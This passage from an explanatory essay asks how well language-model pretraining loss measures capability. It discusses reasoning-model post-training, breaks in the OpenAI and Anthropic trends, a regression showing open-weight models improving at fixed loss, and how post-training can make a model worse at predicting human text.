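OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. If o1 started from GPT-4o's base model, we should expect equal loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

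GPT-4.5's base model predicts OpenAI's code better than the other three do, and would give a typical 100-token passage about 16 times the probability that GPT-4o's would. Ranking the four models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 first, but it scores third, below both reasoning models.

But GPT-4.5 also scores ten points above GPT-4o, the other model in the table without the long-reasoning training, as we would expect from Pachocki's account if their post-training was similar. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and may have had better post-training of other kinds. Still, the figures are consistent with both pretraining and post-training adding capability, and loss measuring only the gains from pretraining. They are a problem only for the view that loss is a sufficient measure by itself, and Pachocki acknowledges that it leaves out progress made after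 pretraining.

This is partly because the loss test gives the model no chance to write out its reasoning. The model reads a fixed text and predicts each token immediately. On a benchmark, a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens before it answers. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, as overfeed.news notes in its summary of Pachocki's essay.

### Two breaks in the trends

The same gap appears over longer periods. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Capability still improved in those years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

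Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

If loss and capability improved together, capability should have accelerated too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a break at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a short note. They think models differ both in base-model loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in either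 can raise benchmark scores. The balance between the two has changed from one OpenAI model to the next.

The index could then keep rising at the same rate even if reinforcement learning contributed most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining contributed more of them in 2026. This is a hypothesis, and METR says that such notes receive less review than its reports. Another possibility is that the indices are too coarse to show such a recent break.

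The break in loss may reflect OpenAI catching up in 2026. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power in a few months. If so, the steep slope may not last.

Anthropic's history helps a little to separate the explanations. Before 2026, its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat, and it then seems to have fallen somewhat faster. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) notes that Anthropic's models did not share in the acceleration of 2024. Their capability scores sped up only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two. The post suggests that the cause was the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic made later. If so, capability accelerated at each company when it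 adopted the new training, regardless of how its loss was changing. This reading is not much more than plausible, because the data are sparse and cover only two companies.

### Capability at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, put a number on how much models improve without any improvement in loss. The study, published in November 2026, covers 19 reasoning models whose weights and base models are both public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous writing that was newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit the formula

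capability score = a + b × base-model loss + c × release date

Here c, the gain per year among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points on Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If two reasoning models are built on base models with equal loss and released 18 months apart, the formula gives the later one a score about ten points higher. The best open-weight models as a group improved by about 20 points over the same 18 months.

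The result hardly depended on which kind of text was used to measure the loss. This partly answers Ord's point about code, but the result covers only open-weight models, and OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more sharply than theirs.

Ivanov reports that the formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90. This means that loss and date together account for 90% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in these 19 scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the formula's typical error would be about three points.

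This does not mean that loss accounts for 90%, or that the formula correctly separates the effects of loss and date. Newer models tend to have lower losses, and when two quantities move together, a regression can fit the scores well without establishing how much each contributes. The confidence interval on c is a better guide to that, and it is wide. A high R² is also easier to get when the models differ as much as these do, because a trillion-parameter model will usually beat one with 8 billion on almost any measure. The 19 models are also not independent, since some come from the same company.

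The fit also doesn't show why later models did better. The release date stands in for every change over time that loss doesn't capture, such as better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, traces from stronger teacher models and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. It could even include improvements in pretraining, if they made base models easier to train further without making them better predictors. So the 52% shouldn't be read as the share of progress due to post-training.

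Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure may also understate the total effect of reinforcement learning, because all 19 models in the regression are reasoning models. The regression therefore leaves out the step from ordinary models to reasoning models, which separates GPT-4o from o1 in Kaplan's figures.

### Does post-training make a model worse at predicting people?

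All the losses in this section so far, except those in the comparison with people, are for base models. Researchers can also measure how well a post-trained model predicts human text, and its answers could improve while its predictions get worse.

The formula for the optimal post-trained model shows when this happens. Averaged over texts that people write in reply to a prompt,

change in loss = log Z(x) − (average r) / β

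In the Australian example, a reward with β at 0.5 raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.88. If people write the three names in the base model's proportions, this raises the loss on that token from 1.03 to 1.46 nats. The model now answers correctly far more often, but it predicts human text less well because it gives too little probability to the two wrong names, which people write half the time.

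But if 95% of people write "Canberra", the same training lowers the loss from 0.73 to 0.26. Above about 72%, people are right often enough that the reward moves the model closer to what they write. In general, if a base model already matched human writing exactly, this training could not improve its predictions of people. But a real base model makes mistakes that people don't, and a reward that removes those mistakes could improve its predictions.

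Researchers have measured the same tradeoff in games, with moves in place of words. Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, a little search for winning moves helped a model predict people's moves, but a lot of search made its predictions worse. These results measure only how often the model's first choice matched the person's move, though, and a model might keep the same first choice while becoming much too confident in it.

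The loss of variety described earlier suggests worse text prediction. A model that always tells the joke about the fork in the road gives a low probability to nearly every other joke a person might tell. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. mention a more extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable.

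The OpenAI and Anthropic curves stop at the base model, so they can't show how large the effect is in practice. A direct measurement would score a base model and its post-trained version on the same unseen human text, and report the losses separately for passages where the writers were right and where they were wrong. The formula predicts that post-training will lower the loss on the correct passages and raise it on the incorrect ones. The test would need to account for format, because the post-trained model has been trained to respond in conversations, and some of its extra loss on a bare web page might come only from the missing conversation format.
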